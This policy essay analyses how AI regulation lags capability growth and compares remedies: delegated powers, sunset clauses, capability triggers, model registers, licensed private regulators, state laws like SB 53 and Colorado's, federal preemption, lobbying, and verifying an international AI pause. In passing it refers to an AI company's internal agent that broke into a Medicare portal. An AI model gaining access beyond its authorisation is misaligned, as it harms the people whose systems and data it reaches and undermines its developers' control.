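METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) puts the doubling time at about 7 months for 2019 to 2025 and 89 days for the period since 2024. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) puts it at roughly four months. All three rows are extrapolations. METR estimated a horizon of at least 16 hours for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, which it evaluated in March 2026. That estimate rules out the slowest row for this period, but it cannot confirm a figure like the one in the last row, because METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks.

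Progress looks less dramatic on Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. The best score has risen steadily by about 14 points a year since September 2024, according to Epoch AI's September 2026 analysis. This may not conflict with the trend in task length, because a fixed number of index points could stand for a fixed multiple of task length, just as each additional point on the Richter scale means ten times the shaking.

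A steady trend would let legislators predict roughly how much higher models will score by the time a law takes effect. At 14 points a year, scores would rise about 37 points in 32 months. But legislators could not tell from the scores which dangerous abilities would come with that increase.

A law tied to a single benchmark can go out of date even faster. When FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of very hard mathematics problems, launched in July 2025, the best model scored about 5 percent. By September 2026 GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6 percent on a corrected version and then solved the last problem no AI had solved, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026). Epoch AI, which runs the benchmark, declared it saturated, meaning it could no longer distinguish the best models from each other.

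Suppose legislators had agreed in July 2025 to require extra safeguards for any model that scored above 50 percent on FrontierMath. With the EU's lag of 32 months, enforcement would begin in March 2028, about 18 months after saturation. The rule would still cover the strongest models, but it could not distinguish worrying models from ordinary ones. Lawyers could also argue about which problems counted, since Epoch AI addressed errors in 42 percent of them.

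### Delegated powers

A legislature can let officials change parts of a law without a new vote. Under the EU's treaties, the Parliament and Council can authorize the Commission to amend "non-essential elements" of a law, and either can block an amendment. The AI Act lets the Commission adjust the 10^25 FLOP threshold this way.

This works for updating an outdated number, but it would not have helped much with ChatGPT. New duties for general-purpose models are hardly a non-essential element, so the Commission would still have needed the legislators to add them.

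Delegation can also weaken a rule. The Omnibus gives the Commission a new power to limit certain AI Act duties for products where another EU law protects people equally well. Officials who can tighten a requirement in months can usually loosen it just as quickly, and companies that want it loosened have fewer people to persuade.

Tekla Emborg, writing for Verfassungsblog, considers the objections that broad delegation weakens democratic control and makes the law less predictable for investors. She replies to the first that Parliament and the Council keep their veto, which is a good answer if they have the staff to follow the Commission's work. She answers the second by pointing to the billions of euros that the EU and its members spend on AI research. This reply is less convincing, because public spending does not show how private investors would react to a rule that might change next year.

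### Expiry dates

An expiry date forces legislators to look at a law again, but a good law can also disappear because they don't renew it in time. The American program that required high-risk chemical plants to protect themselves against terrorists expired in July 2023. The House had voted 409 to 1 to extend it, but a single senator blocked a quick vote in the Senate.

Legislators can also renew a law without reviewing it carefully. Congress repeatedly extended several surveillance powers in the USA PATRIOT Act, once just hours before they expired. A two-year expiry date on frontier AI rules might lead to a careful review, or to a rushed vote that keeps the old thresholds.

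The effect of an expiry date depends heavily on what happens if legislators don't act before it. If the safety requirement would lapse, a developer that dislikes it only has to delay the vote, but if a stricter requirement would replace it, the developer has a reason to help legislators finish on time. Proposals to override state AI laws for three years instead use an expiry date to limit how long the override lasts.

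### Duties triggered by capabilities

A capability trigger lets legislators decide in advance what happens when models improve, so they don't have to pass a new law at that point. For example, a law could require developers to protect a model's weights against foreign spies once the model can find and exploit unknown software flaws without help.

A trigger has the same testing problems as any capability threshold, and it only works for abilities that legislators have imagined. Those who drafted the 2021 proposal could have written excellent triggers for face recognition and still missed language models.

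Tests also become less useful as models improve. A legislature could name the dangerous ability in the statute, let an agency choose the tests, and require it to replace any test once a model scores above 80 percent. The agency would need a supply of harder tests. Suppose it wanted 50 tasks that each take a skilled person a month, or 160 hours, and paid three people $100 an hour to do each task while being timed. That would cost $2.4 million, very little compared with the cost of a frontier model. Finding 150 suitable people would be harder than funding the work, and the results would take at least a month even if everyone worked at once.

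### Emergency powers

Emergency powers shorten the last stage by letting officials act first and justify themselves later. The 45-day suspension in the FRONTIER Act is an example. Gillian Hadfield of Johns Hopkins University proposes another in *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance* (2026). Developers would confidentially report a model's size, training data, test results and known risks to a national register. Companies that buy access to a model would have to check that it was registered, perhaps every time they used it, and stop using it if the government suspended the registration.

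The register would not require agreement about how dangerous AI is. If one developer reported a dangerous ability that its rivals had not tested for, officials could suspend the model while they investigated. The register would work poorly for internal models, such as the agent that entered the Medicare portal, because they have no customers to check it. A criminal with a downloaded copy of a model would not check it either.

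When dangerous models are rare, even a fairly accurate warning sign can produce mostly false alarms. Suppose developers release 100 models a year and one is dangerous. A warning sign appears in 90 percent of dangerous models and 5 percent of safe ones. If officials suspended every model with the warning sign, they would stop about six a year, and five of them would be safe. A mistaken 45-day suspension of a model that earns $55 million a day would cost about $2.5 billion. Preventing a catastrophe might justify that cost, but after five mistaken suspensions, officials will probably hesitate to order another.

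### Licensed private regulators

Hadfield's other proposal, developed with Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, would move detailed rule-making out of government. The government would set an outcome, for instance that a model must not make it easier for terrorists to build a biological weapon than existing tools do. It would then license several private regulators, each with its own tests and technical requirements. Every developer would have to choose one and obey its rules. The government would check whether the private regulators achieved the outcome and could revoke the licenses of any that did not.

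This could reduce the lag because a private regulator can change a test in a week. It can also raise money from investors to develop better tests. Hadfield wants several regulators to compete on finding cheaper and better ways to reach the same result, unlike FINRA, the brokers' regulator, which has no competitors.

Private regulators might also compete to be lenient. Hadfield accepts that they will want to please their customers, but replies that a regulator that fails the government's test loses its license and all its business. With several regulators available, the government could realistically carry out that threat. Rivals would also have a reason to report a competitor that was misleading the government. She concludes that capture is probably no more likely than with public officials, who have campaign donors and future employers to think about.

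Credit rating agencies are a discouraging precedent. For decades, American financial rules relied on ratings from a few officially recognized agencies, and the companies that issued the bonds paid for the ratings. Before 2008 the agencies gave top ratings to mortgage securities that later collapsed, yet the three largest kept their official status. Gujarat's pollution auditors had also competed for customers, with very poor results until the researchers changed who paid them.

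Private regulators of frontier AI would have very few developers to compete for. If three regulators shared six developers equally, losing one would cost a regulator half its income. Hadfield recognizes that a market needs enough scale for competition. Private regulation may suit AI in hiring or lending better, where thousands of companies need a regulator. The government can also count discriminatory hiring decisions. To judge whether a regulator is reducing the risk of biological attacks, it would need the kind of novice trial that Hong and colleagues found inconclusive, because it cannot count attacks that did not happen.

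California adopted a much weaker version when Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 813 on September 9, 2026. An earlier draft would have created a state commission to write minimum and advanced safety standards for AI audits, according to a California Assembly analysis. Under the signed law, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), the state's Government Operations Agency must decide by January 1, 2028 how auditors can qualify as "independent verification organizations." It must also set out how they can lose that status, and it must review its criteria regularly as the technology changes.

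Developers don't have to hire an auditor; the Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney's *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks* calls the framework voluntary. A developer that does hire an auditor pays it directly, but the fee cannot depend on the result. If someone later sues the developer for harm, an audit that followed a standard identified under the law is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. This gives cautious developers a small reason to take part, but careless developers have almost none.

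Hadfield's scheme depends on a duty to use a licensed regulator and an outcome that the regulator must achieve, and SB 813 has neither. Its main value may be to create a list of qualified auditors before a stronger law requires them. Such a list takes time to build, and California is building it before deciding what the audits should require.

### Acting early or waiting for evidence

Early rules can become obsolete almost immediately. China published rules for "deep synthesis," its term for AI-generated media, on November 25, 2022, five days before ChatGPT appeared. Neuillé (2025), in *"The Chicken Or The Egg" Of AI Regulation*, considers them a striking example of obsolescence because new rules for generative AI took effect in August 2023.

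But the mistake lasted less than nine months, and the early rules already required companies to label synthetic content. China's internet regulator can issue new rules without waiting for a parliament, which makes mistakes easier to correct. The EU's early start also helped, because the 2021 proposal gave legislators a bill to which they could add the general-purpose models it had missed. Starting from nothing in 2023 would probably have taken longer.

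Whether to act early depends partly on how hard it is to remove a bad rule. Suppose a rule costs developers $100 million a year and has a one-in-five chance of preventing $2 billion of harm a year, and that two years of research would show whether it works. Acting now prevents an expected $800 million of harm over the two years and costs $200 million. If legislators can repeal a useless rule as soon as the evidence arrives, acting early is clearly better. If a useless rule would stay in force for another eight years, it adds an expected $640 million in costs (0.8 × $100 million × 8), and waiting becomes slightly better.

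This comparison understates the expected harm from waiting, because it assumes that a new rule can start on the day the evidence arrives. If the rule took another 32 months to start, the delay would add almost $1.1 billion in expected harm. Legislators who want to wait for evidence can shorten that delay by first completing the slow stages that don't depend on it, such as hiring experts, setting up a register and deciding who receives incident reports. They could also put a draft requirement through public consultation before anyone knows whether it will be needed.

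However, developers cannot prepare for every proposed rule. Neuillé counts nearly 700 AI bills in American state legislatures in 2024, and Hadfield counts more than 1,000 by mid-2025. Officials who spend their time on the wrong bills also have less left for those that turn out to matter.

### Strengthening society instead of chasing models

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor doubt that the law needs to keep up with every model. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they compare AI with electricity and the internet, which changed society profoundly but over decades. They distinguish inventing new methods from developing useful products, and both from the adoption of those products by people and organizations. A model can improve in months, but a hospital adopting it has to retrain staff, change procedures and work out who is liable for mistakes. Factories took about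 40 years to get the full benefit of electric power because their owners had to redesign buildings and reorganize work to use it.

On this view, time horizons and benchmarks mostly measure invention, while many of AI's effects depend on adoption. Existing regulators of medicine, finance and transport would therefore have more time than the doubling rates suggest, and they already know how their industries fail.

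Narayanan and Kapoor also doubt that safeguards inside a model can prevent most misuse. A model that writes a persuasive email has no way to distinguish a shop that will use it for marketing from a criminal who will use it for fraud. Email filters and banks can often detect the fraud because they have data on the sender, the link and the payment.

They are more worried about attempts to restrict powerful models to a few trusted companies. As training gets cheaper, governments would need increasingly intrusive controls to enforce such restrictions. Defenders could also lose access to tools they need, and if everyone relied on a few models, one flaw could affect everyone at once. They see some hope in software security, because developers can use automated tools to find and fix bugs before attackers discover them.

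Narayanan and Kapoor's alternative is resilience, society's ability to withstand harm and recover from it, whatever the source. Governments would fund defenses, help the maintainers of important software use AI to find flaws, and watch for early signs of trouble. Narayanan and Kapoor also support some regulation of developers, including transparency, incident reporting and protection for whistleblowers. The case for resilience is strongest when nobody can predict what models will do, because good backups help a hospital whether the next attack comes from an AI agent, a criminal gang or a teenager.

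The Medicare intrusion supports them. Fixing the flaw in the portal would have stopped any intruder without requiring the government to know anything about OpenAI's models.

Hadfield disagrees that AI is normal technology in this sense. She argues that if it develops as its builders expect, it will disrupt the methods governments use to regulate everything else. Events in the summer of 2026 give a more specific reason for doubt. Slow adoption protects people from harms that need many users, but the Medicare agent came from inside one company and had no customers. The attack on Hugging Face didn't depend on hospitals or banks changing how they work.

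Defenses also take time to build. Suppose a city needs three years to replace the old computers that run its water supply, and a new hacking ability spreads from the leading developers to freely downloadable models in one year. To finish in time, the city would have to start two years before any developer had the ability. It could do this without a forecast by improving its security generally, but it would have to pay for protection against attacks that nobody had yet seen. Biological defenses can take even longer, and a single successful attack might cause a disaster.

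The cost of defense would also fall unfairly on others, such as a water company or a volunteer who maintains free software, even though developers helped to create the risk. This is another externality. A 1 percent levy on a developer with $40 billion in annual revenue would raise $400 million a year for defenders. Legislators could also require developers to give the maintainers of critical software access to a new model a few months before its release, so that they have time to repair flaws. This would only work if the law covered the developer and rivals elsewhere did not release an equally capable model first.

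## Holding a rule when other states and countries have weaker ones

A rule that covers developers in one place leaves rivals elsewhere free to go faster. In the two-firm game, when both firms are fast, each can expect 30 and the chance of disaster is 20 percent. If Firm A's government requires it to be careful and Firm B's government requires nothing, B stays fast. A's expected result falls from 30 to 10, B's rises from 30 to 70, and the chance of disaster falls to 10 percent.

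The two firms together now get 80 instead of 60, and everyone else faces half the risk. A's government may still want to repeal the rule. Suppose a disaster would cause the public losses of 1,000, in addition to the firms' own losses, so the rule reduces the public's expected losses by 100. If A's government represents 12 percent of the people at risk, roughly California's share of the American population, its residents gain 12 while its firm loses 20. It would need to represent more than 20 percent of those people for their gain to exceed the firm's loss. Legislators who care as much about safety as before can therefore repeal a useful rule, because most of the people it protects live elsewhere.

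Whether a state can maintain a rule alone depends largely on how much the rule slows A down. In the game, a careful firm keeps only 20 of the prize against a fast rival. If a milder rule let it keep more than 40, it would do better than when both firms race. At 45, for example, it would end up with 35 after the risk its rival creates. Publishing a safety framework takes a developer little time, while waiting for an eight-week laboratory trial could make it lose the lead, so a single state can maintain a disclosure duty much more easily than a duty to wait.

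### When strict rules erode and when they spread

American company law is the classic example of a race to the bottom between governments. A company can register in any state, regardless of where it does business. When New Jersey tightened its rules in 1913, many companies moved their registration to Delaware, which has dominated company registration ever since. Scholars still disagree about whether this hurt shareholders. Governments compete like this when a firm can escape a rule by moving, moving costs less than complying, and the government badly wants the firm's taxes or jobs.

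The political scientist David Vogel described the opposite process in *Trading Up* (1995) and called it the California effect. California set stricter limits on car exhaust than the rest of the country. Carmakers met them rather than give up such a large market, and other states copied the limits. The legal scholar Anu Bradford later described a Brussels effect, in which companies follow EU rules worldwide even though no treaty requires it. She argues that this happens only if the market is large, its officials are able and willing to enforce strict rules, and the rules protect people who will not move away, such as consumers. Companies must also find it cheaper to make one product for everyone than a separate version for the strict market.

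In the two-firm game, a strict jurisdiction has more influence over firms elsewhere if its market is large and firms must sell the same product everywhere. Suppose it admits only careful firms, wherever they are based. If Firm B is fast, it loses that market and takes 80 percent of the rest. When the strict jurisdiction makes up a tenth of the world market, B still gets 62 by being fast, compared with 50 by being careful, so it gives up the strict market. When the share is 30 percent, being fast brings only 46, so B becomes careful everywhere. The threshold is a quarter of the world market. If B can sell a careful version in the strict market and a fast one elsewhere, the threshold rises to two-thirds.

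California has about 14 percent of the American economy, and adding New York and Illinois brings the share to about 26 percent. The game's numbers are invented, so they don't show where the real tipping point is, but matching state laws have more force together than any one of them alone.

Frontier AI partly meets Bradford's conditions. A developer usually trains one model for all its customers, so a test before release protects people in every country. But the developer can still withhold a product from a strict market, as Meta did in 2024 when it kept a new model out of the EU and blamed unpredictable regulation. Internal deployment is a bigger gap, because a government cannot threaten to shut an internal model out of its market. Only governments where the developer operates have much power over how it uses such a model.

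The US Constitution also limits how far states can burden trade with other states. In *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), the Supreme Court upheld a California law against selling pork from tightly confined pigs, although nearly all the pork came from elsewhere. The decision helps states that make safety duties a condition of sale, but the justices disagreed about their reasons. A law about how a developer trains its models in another state would be harder to defend.

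### What spread from California

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, three months before California enacted SB 53. According to Popular Information's *The AI industry's $100 million play to influence the 2026 elections*, the bill required developers to publish safety protocols, disclose serious incidents and ensure that their models did not create an unreasonable risk of mass casualties. Governor Hochul signed it that December after legislators agreed to rewrite it to resemble California's law. The rewrite removed the ban on releasing an unreasonably risky model and cut the fines.

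New York kept a shorter reporting deadline than California's, and Illinois later added a yearly audit. So California's law spread and other states built on it, as Vogel would expect, but on the most important point it moved New York toward a weaker requirement.

Developers had reason to accept this kind of spread. A company that already publishes a framework for California needs little extra work to publish it in New York, and it gains if its rivals have to do the same. California does not seem to have lost developers over SB 53, since investors kept investing heavily in its AI companies in the law's first year. This is encouraging for disclosure rules, but it is weaker evidence about a rule that would delay a release by months, because no state has tried one.

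### Colorado's retreat

Colorado tried to lead with a more demanding law, its AI Act of May 2024 (SB 24-205), which covered AI that helps decide who gets a job, a loan, a home or medical care. Developers and the businesses using their systems would have had to assess the risk of discrimination and take reasonable care to prevent it.

Governor Jared Polis had doubts about Colorado's AI law, SB24-205, from the start. He signed it because it would not take effect for almost two years, which left time to change it (The Colorado Sun, 2024). He wrote that he was worried about the state's technology industry (Pluribus News, *Colorado blazes trail with AI regulation bill*). He also asked Congress to override differing state rules and "ensure a level playing field across state lines" (R Street Institute, *Colorado Opens Door to an AI Patchwork as Congress Procrastinates*). A week after he signed,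 business groups told him that legislators had ignored most of their concerns (AFSA, *SB24-205 Industry Letter to Gov. Jared Polis*, 2024). The software company Workday, by contrast, hoped that other states would align with Colorado. Virginia's legislature passed a similar bill in 2025, but its governor vetoed it.

Legislators postponed the law once, to June 30, 2026. On April 9 that year, Elon Musk's company xAI sued, arguing among other things that the law would force it to express the state's views on fairness. The Justice Department joined on April 24, which Tech Times' *Colorado's AI Anti-Discrimination Law Is Dead Before It Ever Took Effect* (2026) calls the first federal move to invalidate a state AI law. Three days later, a judge approved a joint request from xAI and Colorado's attorney general that the state not enforce the law until the court ruled on a later motion. Sponsors introduced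 a replacement on May 1. It passed the two chambers 57 to 6 and 34 to 1, and Polis signed it on May 14.

Colorado's new AI law, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, drops the duty to prevent discrimination, the impact assessments and the disclosures to the attorney general. It keeps notice to the people affected, an explanation within 30 days of an unfavorable decision, and a right to human review (Mondaq's *Colorado AI Law In Flux* (2026)). Senate Majority Leader Robert Rodriguez, who sponsored both laws, called the 2024 law "pretty aggressive" and said he was perhaps a little ahead of his time (CBS News' *Colorado governor signs new AI regulation bill to replace 2024 law* (2026)).

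Polis's fear for local industry is consistent with a race to the bottom, and Colorado was poorly placed to get companies to follow its rule elsewhere. It has about 2 percent of the American economy, and a company can switch off a hiring tool in one state without changing the product in others. But the pressure behind the final retreat came from a lawsuit and the federal government, not from neighboring states offering companies a better deal, and Colorado gave way before any court had ruled. The law also had problems: it covered a very large number of ordinary businesses, and even some consumer advocates had criticized it.

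### Federal attempts to override state laws

Preemption, the overriding of state law by federal law, can end competition between states by replacing their rules with a single one, or it can remove their rules without replacing them. In 2025 Senator Ted Cruz led an effort to stop states from enforcing AI laws for ten years, with no federal safety rules in their place. On July 1 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the provision from a budget bill. A second attempt, attached to the yearly defense bill, also failed, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026).

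President Trump then acted without Congress. In Executive Order 14365, signed on December 11, 2025, he told the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and made states with "onerous" laws ineligible for part of a federal broadband fund. In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission asked for comments on a proposed statement that laws like Colorado's are invalid where they conflict with federal regulation. The privacy group EPIC replied that the commission has no such authority, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). EPIC's director, Alan Butler, had already argued in *The Preemption Fight Goes Far Beyond AI. States Must Persist* (2025) that an executive order alone cannot block state laws. He is right about the order, because a president can sue a state or withhold some money but needs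 a statute to cancel its laws.

Federal pressure can work even without a statute. Utah's HB 286, sponsored by the Republican representative Doug Fiefia, would have required large developers to publish safety plans and report incidents within 15 days. It passed a House committee without dissent. In February 2026 the White House wrote to the state Senate's majority leader that the bill was "unfixable," and it died in the Senate. Fiefia then beat a sitting state senator in the Republican primary with almost 70 percent of the vote, as Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) recounts, and he plans to reintroduce the bill.

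In Congress, sponsors have gradually given up more of the override to win support for federal safety rules:

| Proposal | What would happen to state laws | Federal safety duties in return |
|---|---|---|
| Moratorium, 2025 | States could not enforce AI laws for ten years | None |
| Great American AI Act, draft of June 4, 2026 | No state laws on how developers build models, for three years | Safety frameworks, incident reports, audits every six months |
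| FRONTIER Act, July 23, 2026 | No new state duties for developers on risk transparency, audits or incident reporting | Safety frameworks, incident reports, audits |
| Rep. Trahan's outline, November 19, 2026 | Only weaker state laws would give way | The same, with wider incident reporting and new duties for AI that helps build AI |

The June draft drew wide opposition. Trahan's office said the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois would be "federalized." Brad Carson, head of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, replied that the bill would turn a floor under state legislation into a federal ceiling (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). More than 200 state lawmakers from 42 states signed a letter against the freeze. Two technology trade groups supported the draft, but labor and consumer groups attacked it (Hendrix,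 *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, 2026).

A federal floor leaves the strongest state laws in force and brings the other states up to a minimum. A state that went beyond the minimum would also put its developers at less of a disadvantage than if their rivals had no rule at all. But it is difficult to decide which law is more protective. For example, a state law might require reports within 24 hours but only for injuries, while the federal law allows 72 hours but also covers near misses. The state law would then be stricter on timing but weaker on scope. Congress would have to either let states add individual duties or name someone to compare whole laws.

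### One national rule or several state rules

Matt Schruers, who heads the technology trade group CCIA, argued at a December 1 debate that companies need one standard they can follow in all 50 states. States may define AI products differently, he said, or impose conflicting duties, such as checking users' ages while limiting the data needed to do so. Small firms suffer most because they cannot afford a legal team for each state, and some services might leave the strictest states (Keith (2026), in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*).

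CCIA counted 1,134 state AI bills in 2025, and 131 became law. Its chief economist estimated that preempting state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. As Broadband Breakfast points out, about $561 billion of this is extra tax revenue he expects from faster AI adoption. The estimate rests on CCIA's own assumptions, so it would be a poor basis for legislation.

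The case for a single rule is stronger for AI in hiring or lending, where thousands of businesses must follow every state's law, than for frontier AI. The few frontier developers can meet both a 15-day and a 72-hour reporting deadline by reporting everything within 72 hours. Their obligations would conflict only if one state required something that another forbade, and courts can already resolve conflicts between state and federal law. Still, complying with 50 similar laws can be wasteful, especially if each state requires its own form, definitions and auditor.

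Fiefia called states "laboratories of democracy" that can try out rules and give Congress examples, and states have acted while Congress did not. He accepts that catastrophic risks cross state lines and belong with the federal government, but opposes a three-year freeze because "three years is a lifetime in AI." If time horizons kept doubling every four months, they would grow about 500-fold in that time. A freeze would make sense only if the federal rule were strong and officials could update it quickly. Butler proposed that Congress find the strongest state protections and match them, which would give states less reason to add their own.

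Both sides at the debate wanted more oversight of AI. A developer or legislator can sincerely support a national safety rule and still help delay it by insisting on a form of preemption that the other side will never accept.

### What the midterm elections changed

Democrats won at least 259 House seats to the Republicans' 173 in November, and 56 Senate seats, according to Lau and colleagues. More than half of the voters in an exit poll said that AI and data centers had weighed heavily on their choice. Ted Lieu, the new chair of the House Democratic caucus, would reject a bill that stops states from exceeding federal standards (Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026)). The most likely form of preemption in the next House is therefore a federal floor, which states could exceed.

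A federal law is still unlikely soon. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, so even if every Democrat agreed, they would have to persuade four Republicans. Overriding a presidential veto would take 11 Republican senators and about 31 Republican House members. Trahan may go ahead with the rewritten FRONTIER Act without her Republican co-author, which would please people who want a stronger bill but make Republican votes harder to win. She had not published its full text by the end of November. At the December debate, neither Butler nor Fiefia expected a comprehensive law within a year.

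States may move first. Democrats gained six governorships, for a total of 30, and took full control of six more states. If several states copy SB 53 or Illinois's audit requirement in 2027, companies that want a uniform rule will probably become more willing to accept a strict one.

### Campaign money

The economist George Stigler argued in 1971 that industries often acquire regulation and shape it for their own benefit. This is now called regulatory capture, and it can happen without bribery. A rule may be worth billions to five companies but only a few dollars to each voter, so the companies have much more reason to follow every amendment.

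Two networks of political groups spent heavily on AI in the 2026 elections:

| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Aim | Light federal rules in place of state ones | Stricter regulation |
| Main backers | Investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz; Greg Brockman of OpenAI | Anthropic and other supporters of AI safety |
| Spending on the midterms | At least $54 million | More than $63 million |
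| Candidates elected | 41 of 48 | 10 of 17 |

NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* (2026) reports the spending and results. Together the two networks spent about one day's revenue for a developer that brings in $40 billion a year. The election rates are a weak measure of influence, because Leading the Future backed many candidates in safe seats. It spent over $2 million supporting Byron Donalds for governor of Florida, but he still came out in favor of state AI regulation.

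A New York primary in June drew the most attention. Leading the Future spent $8 million against Alex Bores, who wrote the RAISE Act, and Public First spent $15 million supporting him, but he lost. Other legislators may conclude that writing an AI law is politically risky, which could help the industry more than the defeat of one candidate. But the legislators who wrote California's and Colorado's laws both won seats in Congress, and after the Bores race OpenAI's employees protested so strongly that Brockman dropped a planned donation of another $25 million.

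Even if both sides spent the same amount, opponents of a bill would have more influence than supporters. They can stop it at any one stage, in either chamber or through a presidential veto, while supporters have to win at every stage. Opponents can also agree to accept the bill in exchange for weaker terms.

### Who gained from changes to the bills

Changes to a bill are often better evidence of influence than donations. California's SB 1047 would have required developers of the largest models to take precautions against catastrophic harm. In August 2024, after Anthropic and others had asked for amendments, legislators dropped a proposed state agency for frontier models, replaced criminal penalties for false statements with civil ones, and limited the attorney general's power to sue before any harm had occurred. They also lowered the standard from "reasonable assurance" to "reasonable care."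 Some of these changes were defensible, since nobody knows how to assure that a model is safe, but all of them reduced large developers' obligations or legal risk. Governor Newsom still vetoed the bill in September.

Investors in startups also accuse large developers of favoring regulation because it burdens small competitors. A fixed compliance cost does weigh more heavily on a smaller company. A cost of $2 million a year is 0.005 percent of revenue for a $40 billion company and 2 percent for a $100 million one. A large developer could therefore welcome such a rule even if it did nothing for safety.

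The frontier laws mostly don't support the charge that developers use regulation to burden smaller competitors. Raising SB 53's revenue threshold freed smaller companies from its main duties, and the amendments to SB 1047 protected people who only fine-tune a model at modest cost. So far developers appear to have gained more by weakening the duties on themselves than by creating duties for others. Colorado is a partial exception because its replacement law drops the 2024 law's exemption for small businesses, according to The National Law Review's *Colorado's SB 26-189* (2026), though it also requires much less of everyone.

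The charge could become more accurate as cheaper training brings smaller developers over a fixed compute threshold. Legislators can limit the problem by tying the costly duties to revenue or research spending, as SB 53 does, and by publishing who asked for each amendment. They should be as suspicious of a company that asks for a single weak national rule as of a company that asks for a strict rule with expensive paperwork.

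### Strict rules in a world of looser ones

No legislature can set a minimum standard for all countries, as Congress can for US states. A government considering a strict rule will hear that it is giving a foreign rival the lead. The EU postponed its requirements for high-risk AI systems after similar worries about competitiveness. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) calls this reasoning the "Regulation Sacrifice," the belief that a country must give up safety rules to win the AI race.

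Abiri's best argument is that a country that permanently drops its safeguards gains only a brief lead, since the performance gap between American and Chinese systems fell from 9 to 2 percent in thirteen months. He also argues that regulation need not slow innovation and that clear rules can attract investment. If so, Firm A would keep more of the prize, and a one-sided rule would be much easier to hold.

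The same evidence can support the opposite conclusion. If rivals catch up within about a year, a strict country also gets only about a year of protection before a developer elsewhere has the same dangerous capability. And in the racing models, a brief lead can be very valuable if the first firm to arrive gets most of the reward. Abiri's argument works best for the many safeguards that barely slow development, such as incident reports, secure storage of model weights and protection for whistleblowers, which a country can keep whatever others do. A limit on the pace of development slows a country's firms far more, and few governments will keep one for long unless their rivals accept it too.

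## Making and verifying agreements between rival powers

Two governments may both prefer a slower pace of AI development and still be unable to keep to it. An agreement between them needs a defined limit, a way to detect breaches, and enough time to respond before it is too late. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) cites a 1989 American assessment of a nuclear arms treaty, which treated collecting information about cheating, judging how much it mattered, and having countermeasures ready in time as separate tasks.

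Even defining the limit in an AI agreement is hard. In Gan's paper, both countries stop research that makes models more capable and continue safety research, but the two kinds of research overlap. Training models on human feedback began partly as safety work, and it also made chatbots useful enough to sell. A cap on computation is easier to check, but better training methods let developers build more capable models within the same cap.

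### How a pause runs out of time

Gan's working paper, dated November 2026, examines how long two rival powers could sustain a pause. In its scenario, a leader and a follower six months behind both stop at the point where AI can automate machine-learning engineering. If the follower then advances in secret while the leader stays paused, the leader's response window is the time the follower needs to catch up.

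The follower advances through its own research and through diffusion, the spread of the leader's methods. Diffusion closes a fixed share of the remaining gap each month, so it slows down as there is less left to learn. If the follower's own research moves at a constant speed,

catch-up time = ln(1 + share closed × gap ÷ own speed) ÷ share closed.

Suppose a follower trails the leader by 100 points, diffusion closes 13.3 percent of the remaining gap each month, and the follower's own research adds 3.4 points a month. At first the follower gains 16.7 points a month, a rate that would close the gap in six months. By the time 20 points remain, it gains only about 6 a month. Catching up takes 12 months, twice as long as the initial rate suggests.

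Gan's full model also starts with a window of 12 months. He takes both this figure and the six-month lag from the AI Futures Project. But the window shrinks during the pause because both countries keep building data centers. In the model, computing power doubles every six months and research capacity grows with its square root, so research capacity doubles every year. A follower that starts cheating after a year has the same distance to cover with twice the research capacity, and it catches up in 8.6 months. If it starts after two years, it catches up in 5.7 months, although the visible gap has not changed.

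A shorter window makes cheating harder to deter. In Gan's example, each country values mutual restraint at 2.5, an open race at 1.0 and a successful secret advance at 3.2. A cheater that the other side catches in time ends up in the open race. Cheating therefore doesn't pay if

2.5 ≥ chance of being caught × 1.0 + chance of escaping × 3.2,

which requires a 32 percent chance of being caught. As the window shrinks, inspectors have to reach that 32 percent in less time, which costs more. Each country gains 1.5 from restraint (2.5 − 1.0) and will not pay more than that for monitoring.

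| Months into the pause | Response window in months | Cost of enough monitoring, per country | Gain from restraint, per country |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 0.86 | 1.5 |
| 6 | 10.3 | 1.01 | 1.5 |
| 12 | 8.6 | 1.20 | 1.5 |
| 18 | 7.1 | 1.46 | 1.5 |
| 24 | 5.7 | 1.80 | 1.5 |

The cost reaches 1.5 at 18.9 months into the pause, when the window has shrunk to 6.89 months, which Gan calls the critical window. Inspectors could still deter cheating after that, but neither country would find the agreement worthwhile.

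Changing one assumption at a time moves the date a long way:

| Assumption | Last month in which cooperation holds |
|---|---|
| Main example | 18.9 |
| Both countries do the same safety research, and inspectors verify it | 25.5 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never holds |
| A country needs two months to restart its own program | 10.9 |
| Computing power doubles every three months | 10.9 |
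| The follower has as much computing power as the leader | Never holds |

Matched safety research makes the pause itself safer, so restraint is worth more to both countries and cheating is less tempting. If monitoring costs half as much, cooperation lasts almost to the end of the planned 36-month pause, when too little time remains for a cheater to catch up before the scheduled restart. If monitoring costs twice as much, enough of it would cost each country 1.72 on the first day, more than the 1.5 the country gains.

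Gan assumed most of these inputs. He acknowledges that no evidence guided his choice of how much the two countries value survival and strategic control, so the results are precise only in their arithmetic. They also depend heavily on how dangerous a race would be, which his main example sets at a 40 percent chance of catastrophe. When he used the 80 percent from his own simulation of a race, the leader at first preferred to keep waiting even after catching the follower cheating, because restarting was too dangerous. Its threat to respond was therefore not credible until safety research had made a race less dangerous, and cooperation held only from month 6.1 to month 10.4.

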